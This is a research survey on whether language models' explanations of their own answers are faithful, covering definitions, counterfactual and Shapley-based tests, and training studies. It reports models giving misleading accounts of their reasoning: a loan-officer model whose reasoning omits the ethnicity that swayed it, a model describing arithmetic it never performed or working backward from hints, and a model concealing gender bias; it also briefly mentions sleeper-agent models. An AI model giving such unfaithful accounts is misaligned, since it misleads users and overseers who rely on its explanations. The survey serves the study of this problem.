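# Faithfulness of language models' explanations of their own answers

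## What makes an explanation faithful rather than merely convincing

When a language model explains its own answer in prose, researchers call the result a self-explanation. In explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the process that produced the answer, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. A reader who sees only the text can judge its plausibility but can't directly check its faithfulness.

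Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show the problem in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, where they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer. One applicant was a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567, who wanted $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When an otherwise identical application described him as African American, the model called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan. The published excerpts of the model's reasoning don't mention ethnicity in either case.

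Either explanation, read alone, would probably satisfy a bank's auditor. The decisions in a single pair could differ by chance, since a model's output varies from run to run. But over 1,490 applications, the model approved the versions with a minority ethnicity 6 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, its reasoning cited ethnicity only 1.7% of the time.

The janitor's file produced a chain of thought, which is reasoning a model writes before giving its answer. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains an example. Researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When a user asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying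 the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that developers train models on examples of explanations written by people who cannot see how the model works. This training rewards an explanation for being convincing, whether or not it is true of the model. They also see a reason for hope, because the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so the information needed for a faithful explanation is in principle available to it.

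### Two properties that come apart

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the distinction its current form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on natural language processing. They define plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They wrote before chatbots and largely about heat-maps, which score each word of an input by its importance to the decision, but their definitions apply unchanged to models' explanations of their own answers.

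An explanation can be faithful or convincing without being both. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If researchers instead asked people how they would decide and presented their answers as the model's reasons, the explanation would be perfectly plausible but unrelated to the model. Even a model that reaches a wrong answer by bad reasoning explains itself faithfully if it sets out that reasoning.

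Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and makes a legal decision on that basis. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

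It isn't enough for an explanation to help people decide well, because it can do so without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented heat-map system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model more often when it is right and perform better at their task. Yet the highlighting only signals whether the answer is correct and has no connection with how the model decided on it. The effect doesn't require such an extreme system, because any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance.

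### Rules for testing

That case supports one of the paper's five guidelines, which is not to infer faithfulness from how well users do at a task. Another is to state which of the two properties a study tests, since many papers had conflated them or named neither.

Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human ratings of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's process, and if they understood the process they would not need the explanation. Later evidence supports this. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school-level arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 participants to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed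 the later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

The experiment may exaggerate the gap somewhat. In one example, the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Deleting it changes what the model writes next but has no obvious effect on the arithmetic, so readers looking for the steps that matter to the solution would overlook it. Still, if people cannot see which sentences influence which others, their ratings can hardly be used to show that a text is faithful.

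The paper rules out gold labels for a similar reason. Gold labels are the answers or important words that human annotators have marked as correct. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may look wrong to an annotator. Scoring against gold labels therefore favours explanations that match what people think the model should have done.

The remaining guideline concerns models that their designers call "inherently interpretable", meaning that the design itself is supposed to provide the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this claim needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, which assigns a weight to each part of the input. Many researchers had assumed that these weights directly showed which parts mattered. Lyu and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put almost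 no attention on words such as "he" and "she", though it still used gender to decide.

Chains of thought also seem trustworthy, because they come before the answer and look like the work that produced it. Sometimes they do reflect that work. When Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

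### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. Researchers had instead designed tests for each paper's own purposes, and Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It implies that a method of explanation is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. It also implies that an explanation is unfaithful if following it leads to different predictions from the model's own. Tests of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model are based on this second criterion.

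Lyu and colleagues point out that sorting programs are a counterexample to the assumption that models with the same outputs must have the same explanation. One program might take the items of a list one by one and insert each into its proper place among those already sorted. Another might split the list in half, sort each half, and merge them. Both return the same result for any list of numbers, but an accurate explanation of one would be false of the other. A test that required identical explanations would therefore fail an accurate explanation method and pass one that described both programs in the same words.

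Only one half of the "if and only if" fails. Identical behavior does not establish identical reasoning, so an explanation can yield the right predictions and still be unfaithful, as in the addition example, where carrying the 1 also gives 95. The other half still holds, at least for programs without randomness. Identical reasoning gives identical behavior, so an explanation that yields the wrong predictions must have something wrong or missing in it.

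Under the *prediction assumption*, a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method would therefore be unfaithful if it explained two near-identical cases differently when the model had decided both the same way. Lyu and colleagues challenge this with two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. A model could recognize one cat by its body shape and the other by its ears. Different explanations would then be correct, and a tester who saw them differ could not tell whether an explanation was unfaithful or the model's reasoning was unstable.

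The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If it holds, a heat-map can be faithful, and researchers can check it by erasing the words it marks as important and seeing whether the decision changes. But words often don't contribute independently. In "not bad", for example, each word's contribution depends on the other, so a fixed score for each word can't represent it.

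Jacovi and Goldberg presented the assumptions as a description of how the field worked and left the debate over their merits for later. They wrote that they "do not necessarily endorse" the linearity assumption.

### Why they proposed degrees of faithfulness

By 2020 researchers were mostly using these assumptions to refute one another's methods. Someone would propose a way of explaining models, and someone else would find a case where it failed. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely, even for good methods, because an explanation has to leave out part of the process it describes. Otherwise it would be as unreadable as the printout of weights. The model can therefore reason in more ways than the explanations can distinguish, so on some inputs the explanation won't match the reasoning, and anyone who searches long enough will find such an input.

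The argument is sound, but it covers methods applied across all inputs and does not show that any particular explanation is false. Leaving out a detail is also a much smaller fault than naming a cause that played no part.

They proposed grading faithfulness and asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. The grade could vary by model and task. For example, a method might be reliable for judging whether film reviews are positive but unreliable for answering questions. The grade could also vary across inputs, so that users could rely on explanations for one group of similar inputs even if the method fails on others. The loan study's results suggest what such a grade might record. Across its experiments, changing the tested attribute typically flipped between 5% and 20% of decisions. For the other loan applications, reasoning that leaves the attribute out may be adequate,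 and a single verdict of "unfaithful" would not distinguish them from the applications where the decision flipped.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness comes in degrees but did not say how to compute the degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), on a technique that turns a model's internal activity into text, adopts their view. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls their framework under-specified in its operational details and proposes measuring how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. A November 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still called faithfulness "an open validation problem".

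### Do the assumptions survive in language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues go further in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper. They argue that all three assumptions fail for language models and that existing tests are therefore unsuitable for self-explanations. Their three premises are true, but they do not support this conclusion equally.

They argue against the model assumption by pointing out that the same model, given the same input, can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. Researchers therefore can't draw conclusions from a single run, but they can still test explanations by comparing rates over many runs or inputs, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, or by removing the random choice of words, as Levy and colleagues did by having the model always take its most probable next word. The sorting programs are a deeper objection to the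 model assumption because they involve no randomness.

They argue against the prediction assumption by pointing out that removing a comma, or asking for an explanation, can change the output. This sensitivity is strictly compatible with the assumption, because a comma that changes the decision may also change the reasoning. But it undermines the tester's idea of a "similar input", because the model may treat two sentences very differently even if they mean the same to a person. So when an edit flips an answer, the meaning of the edit may not be the cause. To show that it is, researchers need either a baseline of meaningless edits for comparison or an effect with a consistent direction. The loan result has a consistent direction, since the flips favored minority applicants, whereas fragility alone would flip decisions about equally both ways.

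The premise about linearity is the most serious, and Herrewijnen and colleagues partly take it back. Masking tests remove the words an explanation cites and rely on the answer changing as a result. But language models can answer from background knowledge. They may still assign a sentiment to a review without any words that express sentiment, and they answer questions whose text lacks the necessary information. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that masking is unreliable. In the same passage, they concede that an unchanged answer can itself be evidence of unfaithfulness, since an explanation that attributes the answer to certain words has not identified its true basis if the model gives the same answer without them.

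The concession is right in many cases, and it turns part of the objection into an argument for masking, because a test of faithfulness should catch a model that cites the text while answering from memory. But the concession is too strong as a general rule. A model may have relied on the cited words while they were there and used something else once they were removed. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) makes a similar point about an experiment that erased reasoning steps from a model's parameters, where an unchanged answer could mean that the explanation was unfaithful, that the erasure had missed its target, or that the model had several valid routes to the answer. An unchanged answer after masking therefore shows that the cited words weren't necessary, but they may still have contributed.

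A changed answer is also ambiguous, because masked text is unnatural and may cause the model to refuse or guess. Madsen and colleagues describe fixing this by including masked inputs in training so that the model handles them normally. Researchers had done this with GPT-2 by 2021. Outsiders testing a finished commercial model can't use this method because they don't control its training.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want the field to pay more attention to actionability, meaning whether explanations help people act. They do not offer it as a substitute for faithfulness, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". If so, people still need a way to find out which explanations are unfaithful.

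## Tests that change the input and check the explanation

Researchers can rarely see how a model reached an answer, so most tests of faithfulness change the input and observe what the model does. In one design, the tester edits the input, and if the model's answer changes, the explanation has to mention the edit to pass. In the other, the model proposes an edit that should change its answer, and the tester checks whether it does.

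### When the tester makes the change

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the counterfactual test. One example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. The researchers then inserted "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis. The model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black, but its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person". The explanation failed the test because it didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

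To find such words, the researchers tried 16 random adjectives and adverbs in each input, along with insertions from a second model that they had trained to change answers. They ran the test on T5-base, a small, early language model. The worst result was on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, where they found unfaithful explanations for 59% of the questions. In that setup, one model wrote the explanation and another read it before answering, so these were not strictly self-explanations. When a single model produced both the explanation and the answer, the highest figure was 51%.

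The 59% is the product of two rates. At least one inserted word changed the answer on 67% of the questions, and in 88% of those cases the explanation did not contain the inserted word. Trying more words would raise the first rate and therefore the product, which is one reason Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. They also proposed an input reconstruction test, which builds a new input from the reasons in an explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer.

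A model can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The explanation will contain any word the tester inserts, but it won't show a reader which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and proposed the correlational counterfactual test. This test also counts the insertions that made little difference, and measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little effect. A model that repeats everything gets no credit, because it mentions both kinds equally often.

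They also changed how the test measures influence. The original version counts a word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, because the top answer changes, but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%. Siegel and colleagues instead used the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers and halves the sum:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

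Here P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion. In one example, Llama 2 70B was told that four horses were pulling a carriage and judged the hypothesis that the horses were scrawny. It gave neutral 75.0%, contradiction 23.6% and entailment 0.1%. When the researchers inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, neutral fell to 4.9%, contradiction rose to 94.4% and entailment stayed the same. The changes are 70.1, 70.8 and 0 percentage points, and half their sum gives a distance of about 0.70. The new explanation mentioned the inserted word: "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny". The score is the correlation, over all insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation contains the inserted word. A score of 0 means that a mention doesn't indicate how much the word influenced the model's prediction.

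The two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. On ECQA, another set of common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B's explanations left out 24.1% of the words that changed its answer, against 29.3% on e-SNLI, so its ECQA explanations look more faithful. But the correlation was lower on ECQA (0.083) than on e-SNLI (0.411), which makes them look less faithful. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they included influential words along with unimportant ones. This style probably came from the 20 examples in the model's prompt, since the people who wrote ECQA's explanations had to justify the right option and refute the wrong ones.

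Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* and found that correlation has its own bias. Randomly inserted words rarely change an answer. Only 1.4% of insertions did so for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense. When influential words are this rare, mentioning words that had no effect lowers a model's score more than leaving out influential ones.

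The formula for a yes-or-no version of the test shows how much the score depends on the share of insertions that are influential. Suppose one model's wordy explanations mention 90% of influential words and 50% of harmless ones, while another's concise explanations mention 50% and 10%. The gap is 40 points for both. If half of all insertions were influential, both models would score 0.44. If only 1.4% were, the wordy model would score 0.09 and the concise one 0.15. Correlations from different datasets are therefore not strictly comparable, which somewhat weakens the contrast between ECQA and e-SNLI. The contrast remains, though, because the ECQA explanations mentioned strongly influential words hardly more often than harmless ones.

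To get around the bias, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of several lengths. Across all the lengths, they measured how well the explanations distinguished words that influenced the answer from words that didn't, based on which words they mentioned. Larger models did better on this measure and on the older ones. The researchers caution that these were ordinary common-sense tasks, where an accurate model probably doesn't have to choose between a convincing explanation and a faithful one.

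The inserted words are a problem too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that random insertions are often irrelevant or incoherent. The 2025 study kept only the 5% that a language model judged most natural, and some of these were still strange. In one example, the text described an older man sweeping the ground, and the hypothesis was that he was outdoors. Adding "greyish" before "building" in the text moved Qwen 2.5 72B from 99.8% neutral to 93.8% entailment. The explanation didn't mention "greyish", and it is hard to imagine a sensible one that would. The omission is real, but the model may also just be sensitive to small changes in wording.

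In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change concepts instead of words. A second language model rewrites each question to swap or remove one concept, such as the candidates' genders. The score is the correlation between each concept's effect on the answers and how often the explanations cite it. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job 74% of the time, and still preferred the woman 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

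On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The margins of error overlap widely, so this is weak evidence against the trend for larger models to be more faithful. Matton and colleagues also found that the models were unfaithful in different ways, which the scores don't show. GPT-4o more often declined to choose between two people because the question mentioned their social identity, but gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. GPT-3.5 more often concealed a social bias, which may be more harmful.

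### When the model proposes the change

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked the model only for three types of explanation that a tester can act on, and devised a check for each. For a counterfactual self-explanation, the model edits the input in a way that should change its answer. Llama 2 70B, for example, rejected a candidate for a senior software job. When the researchers asked for a small edit that would make it accept the candidate, it replaced the candidate's biology degree with one in computer science. It then accepted the edited résumé, so the explanation passed.

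For feature attribution, the model lists the words it needs in order to answer, and the researchers blank them out. For redaction, the model blanks out the words itself. In both cases, the model should then be unable to answer, so the prompt offers "unknown" as a possible answer. Madsen and colleagues call these self-consistency checks. Some critics argue that such tests show only self-consistency, though Siegel and colleagues disagree.

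The model has to judge the edited input in a fresh session. In the original conversation, it has just read a request for a text with the opposite answer, and it might give that answer only because of the request.

In 2024 the researchers ran the checks on two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon and the first Mistral 7B, and no type of explanation was reliable in every case. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals worked only on film reviews. Its lists of important words worked only on simple questions about where someone is and on judgments of whether a passage supports a statement. On film reviews, the most faithful type was counterfactuals for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redaction for Falcon 40B. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B, but some other prompt might have worked, so a failed check doesn't prove that a model is unable to explain itself.

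*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that counterfactuals work well for judging sentiment, with those from Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B changing the model's answer at least 94% of the time. The same study supports Herrewijnen and colleagues' objection to masking, which also applies to the other two checks. When the researchers obscured an entire review, only 19% of Llama 3 8B's responses pointed out that the review was missing.

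Madsen and colleagues discarded every input that the model had classified wrongly, because their prompt asked for the opposite of the correct answer. If a model had misread a positive review as negative, the prompt would have asked it to make the review negative, and it could have passed without changing a word. But this exclusion conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against gold labels, because a model's mistakes need explaining too. Madsen and colleagues could have kept these inputs by asking for the opposite of whatever the model had answered, as Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) did in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*.

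### Passing by changing too much

A model could also pass these checks by listing every word as important or blanking out the entire text, which is no more informative than repeating the whole input. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for redaction but did not see models do it. They did see something close to this with counterfactuals, when they asked Llama 2 70B to make a hostile review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible. The model rewrote the whole review as praise, calling the film "a must-see for anyone interested in Australian history". In a fresh session it classified the new text as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful, even though it shows only that the model considers a glowing review positive.

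Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, judge a counterfactual by two properties. It is valid if the model's answer changes when it sees the edited input in a new session. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have changed the answer. Nobody can check minimality in ordinary text, because there are too many possible edits, so the researchers used tables small enough that they could test the model on every possible case. In one, which had only 1,920 combinations, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. Because they had the model's answer for every case, the researchers could find the nearest case with a different answer. They then measured how far the model's own edit went beyond it, as a fraction of the greatest distance between any two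 cases.

The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When the models were given no instruction about the size of their edits, the edits usually changed the model's answer but were much larger than needed. All of o3's edits were valid, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, 46% of its edits produced the largest house in the table, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. An edit that large would change almost any model's answer, so we learn very little from it about o3's.

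When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models often made edits that were too small. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The valid edits were close to minimal, but no model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any dataset. An invalid edit may name the right feature and stop just short of the threshold, though the study's main measure doesn't show how often this happened. Such an edit would still mislead anyone who acted on it. For example, a patient who lowered their blood pressure to the suggested level would find that the model's prediction had not changed.

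Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. The models' answers seemed stable enough to predict, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty measuring distance could not fully explain the failures either, since o3 picked the closest of four cases every time in a separate test. In 30 chains of thought, a version of DeepSeek-R1 never tried to work out what it would answer itself, and it often wrote as if the prediction came from some other system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another session.

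The results from Kalyvas and colleagues look more encouraging. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for minimal edits to film reviews and e-SNLI premises. With the basic prompt, the share of film review edits that changed the model's answer rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest. For Qwen, it rose from 17% to 94%. Across all settings, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points. The edits also left most of the text intact.

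These results don't contradict the ones from the tables. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original, but could not tell whether a smaller edit would have worked. The tasks also differ. A model that replaces "dull" with "engaging" in a review will probably change its own verdict, because almost any reader would change theirs. That edit requires only knowledge of what words mean, whereas finding the age at which the model's prediction of someone's income changes requires some knowledge of the model itself. Madsen and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that a model could pass without any knowledge of its own workings if it imitated people well enough, both in answering and in editing.

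Kalyvas and colleagues also had the model first list the words behind its answer and then edit only those. These edits usually stayed closer to the original and overlapped more with the evidence that human annotators had marked. But they did not reliably change the answer more often, so the extra step did not make the explanations consistently more faithful. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, the success rate fell from 94% to 83%.

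### Training models to explain themselves

If ordinary training doesn't encourage faithful explanations, researchers could try training models to give them, but nobody has a stock of true explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate explanations instead. They blanked out each word of an input in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They used that word to make one-word explanations of the same three types that Madsen and colleagues had tested, then trained two Tulu-2 models, which are based on Llama 2, to produce them.

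On tweets, the larger model's pass rate rose from 14% to about 26% for naming the important word, from 11% to 20% for redacting it, and from 30% to 60% for counterfactuals. Training on the correct answers alone did not produce such gains. On one task, however, the larger model's counterfactuals got worse.

Training on one type of explanation also improved the others. A model trained only to name the important word became better at blanking it out and at replacing it to change the answer. Transfer to new tasks was weaker. Models trained on tweets to name the important word improved by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news topics, while the other two types transferred poorly.

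The models may simply have learned the test, since the training examples came from much the same procedure of blanking out words. Doi and colleagues looked at which words a trained model chose and found "hate" and "love" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, which rules out a memorized list. This doesn't show that the model had learned about its own decisions, because a good general sense of which words matter would produce the same pattern.

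The one-word limit was meant to stop models from passing by naming or changing too many words, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. On tweets, even the explanations the researchers constructed passed only 30% of the time for the larger model, which suggests that most tweets contain no single word whose removal would change the answer. The trained model's 26% is therefore close to the best it could have done, and many of its failures may be due to the tweet rather than the explanation.

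## Whether the tests measure faithfulness or only self-consistency

A model can pass the tests described so far even if its explanations are untrue. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, went further and argued that such tests don't measure faithfulness at all. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation is faithful only if it matches the process inside the model that produced the answer.
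2. Existing tests compare only outputs. They change what the model reads and check whether its answers and explanations still fit together.
3. A faithful explanation will fit the model's other outputs, but an unfaithful one may fit them too.
4. The tests therefore measure self-consistency, meaning agreement between an explanation and the model's other behavior.

In support of the third premise, Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model might produce its answer and its explanation by separate routes that share no parameters. A "sleeper agent", a model with a harmful behavior that appears only under certain conditions, could give consistent outputs on everything a tester tries. Passing is also provisional, because the tester may not yet have found the edit that exposes an inconsistency. They compare this kind of testing to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours. They would prefer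 something like a lie detector, which picks up signs that the suspect can't easily suppress.

Siegel and colleagues replied in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They argue that if changing part of an input changes the model's output, the tester has learned that the model's true reasoning depends on that part in that context. When the word "joyous" changed Llama 2 70B's answer about the scrawny horses, the decision really did depend on that word. The test then checks whether the explanation reflects this dependence.

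They also doubt that looking inside the model is enough to make a test sound. In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced a method that used a model's internal activity to detect when it gave an answer it "knew" was untrue. Later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

Both sides accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Siegel and colleagues don't claim that passing a test proves an explanation faithful, but they dispute the second premise, or at least the idea that comparing outputs reveals nothing about the model's internal process. They have the better case on this point, because changing a model's inputs and observing its outputs gives evidence about the process that connects them.

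Tests that change the input show which parts of it mattered, but usually not how the model used them. Suppose a tester changes Claude's sum from 36 + 59 to 46 + 59. The answer changes to 105, and an explanation that mentions the 46 and says Claude carried the 1 would pass, even if Claude never carried anything.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed their own measure, CC-SHAP, which they consider a step closer to the model's inner workings. It compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

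The calculation starts with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the input's tokens (words or pieces of words), and the payout is the probability that the model gives to its output. The researchers hide various sets of tokens and record how the probability changes when token *j* is added:

φⱼ = Σ w(S) × [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)]

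S is a set of other tokens, and val(S) is the output's probability when the model sees only those tokens. The weights w(S) make the sum an average over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. A positive value means the token made the output more likely. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra token, so the researchers sample some at random. Even so, one example takes about four minutes.

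They then divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values:

rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|

This puts every contribution between −1 and 1, which makes confident and hesitant predictions comparable. The answer is a single token, so it needs only one set of contributions. The explanation has many tokens, so the researchers calculate a set for each one and average them. The score is the cosine similarity between the answer's contributions and the explanation's average contributions. It is 1 if the two sets have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites.

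For an invented example, take a film review that consists of the words "funny", "moving" and "overlong", which a model judges to be positive. Suppose the three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 to the answer, but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. The squares in each set add up to 0.46, so the score is

(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.6) / (√0.46 × √0.46) = 0.09 / 0.46 ≈ 0.20

The score is low because "overlong" did most to produce the explanation, while "funny" did most to produce the answer.

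Now suppose the model explains that the review is positive because the film is overlong, and that being funny and moving counts against a positive rating. This explanation cites the right words but reverses their roles. The words' contributions to it could easily be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 0.96, because having "funny" in the review makes the model more likely to write "funny" in either role. The plus and minus signs don't prevent this, because they record whether a word made the explanation's text more likely, not whether the text presents it as a reason for or against the answer. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own test, which would not penalize an illogical explanation that mentioned the right words.

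A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, an explanation can be faithful only if the input words contribute to it much as they contribute to the answer. But an explanation has to be a readable sentence, so it may draw on words it needs for context even if they had little effect on the answer.

They class CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency too. But if it does bring researchers closer to the model's workings, that would support Siegel and colleagues' position. CC-SHAP computes Shapley values by hiding parts of the input and recording the output probabilities, so it doesn't examine the model's weights or internal activity. Because it hides words, it also has the weaknesses of masking.

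Other methods do examine or alter the model's internals. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that erases reasoning steps from a model's parameters. *NeuroFaith* (2025) compares explanations with an analysis of the model's internal mechanisms.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, applied the idea behind CC-SHAP on a larger scale by replacing Shapley values with estimates that need less computation. They tested two small Llama 3 models on more than 85,000 decisions, with about five explanations for each. Cosine similarity hardly distinguished between explanations of the same answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, the lowest-scoring explanation averaged 0.077 and the highest-scoring 0.087. Comparing only the rank order of the tokens gave a wider gap,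 with averages of 0.05 and 0.32.

The researchers prefer the rank order because it spreads the scores more widely, but that doesn't show that the higher-scoring explanations are truer. The scores also depended on how the researchers estimated importance. In the same setting, the average rank correlation was 0.18 with a method that hides tokens and 0.42 with one based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's internal representation. Training a model to score better with one method did not improve its scores with the other.

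### One model, many verdicts

Earlier studies used different models and datasets, so their results were hard to compare. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests and CC-SHAP on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, and called the results the Comparative Consistency Bank. The models, all now old, were versions of Llama 2, Falcon, the first Mistral 7B and GPT-2.

The bank includes two ways to test chains of thought, both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. The chain of thought fails if the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Lanham and colleagues alter the chain of thought itself. If the model relies on its reasoning, its answer should change when they cut the chain short, add a mistake or replace it with dots, but not when they reword it.

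For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% on the hint test to 65% on the counterfactual test. Parcalabescu and Frank see such disagreement as evidence that these tests don't measure faithfulness. The disagreement shows that the tests can't all measure the same thing, but some could still measure faithfulness, or a part of it.

The counterfactual test measured post-hoc explanations and the hint test measured chains of thought, so the two figures describe different texts. Even among the tests on chains of thought, results ranged from 1% to 58%. A bigger problem is that the model did no better than guessing, which would get 33% of the problems right. It got 23% right when it answered directly and 32% with a chain of thought, so there may have been little reasoning for an explanation to describe.

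GPT-2's results are even less informative, because its answer stayed the same after nearly every edit. On e-SNLI it therefore scored 100% on the hint and rewording tests, where an unchanged answer counts as a pass, and 0% on the other three tests of its chains of thought, where the same result counts as a failure.

Chat models generally scored higher than their base models, most clearly on CC-SHAP for Llama 2 and Mistral. On post-hoc explanations for e-SNLI, Mistral 7B scored −0.08 and its chat version 0.18. Chat models did not score higher on every test, however. The chat version of Llama 2 7B did much better than the base model on the hint test (38% against 1%) but worse on the test that replaced its reasoning with dots (27% against 57%).

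Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with model size between 7 and 40 billion parameters, but could not rule one out. A score near 50% on 100 examples has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so a comparison this small could easily have missed the trend that Siegel and colleagues later found across 75 models.

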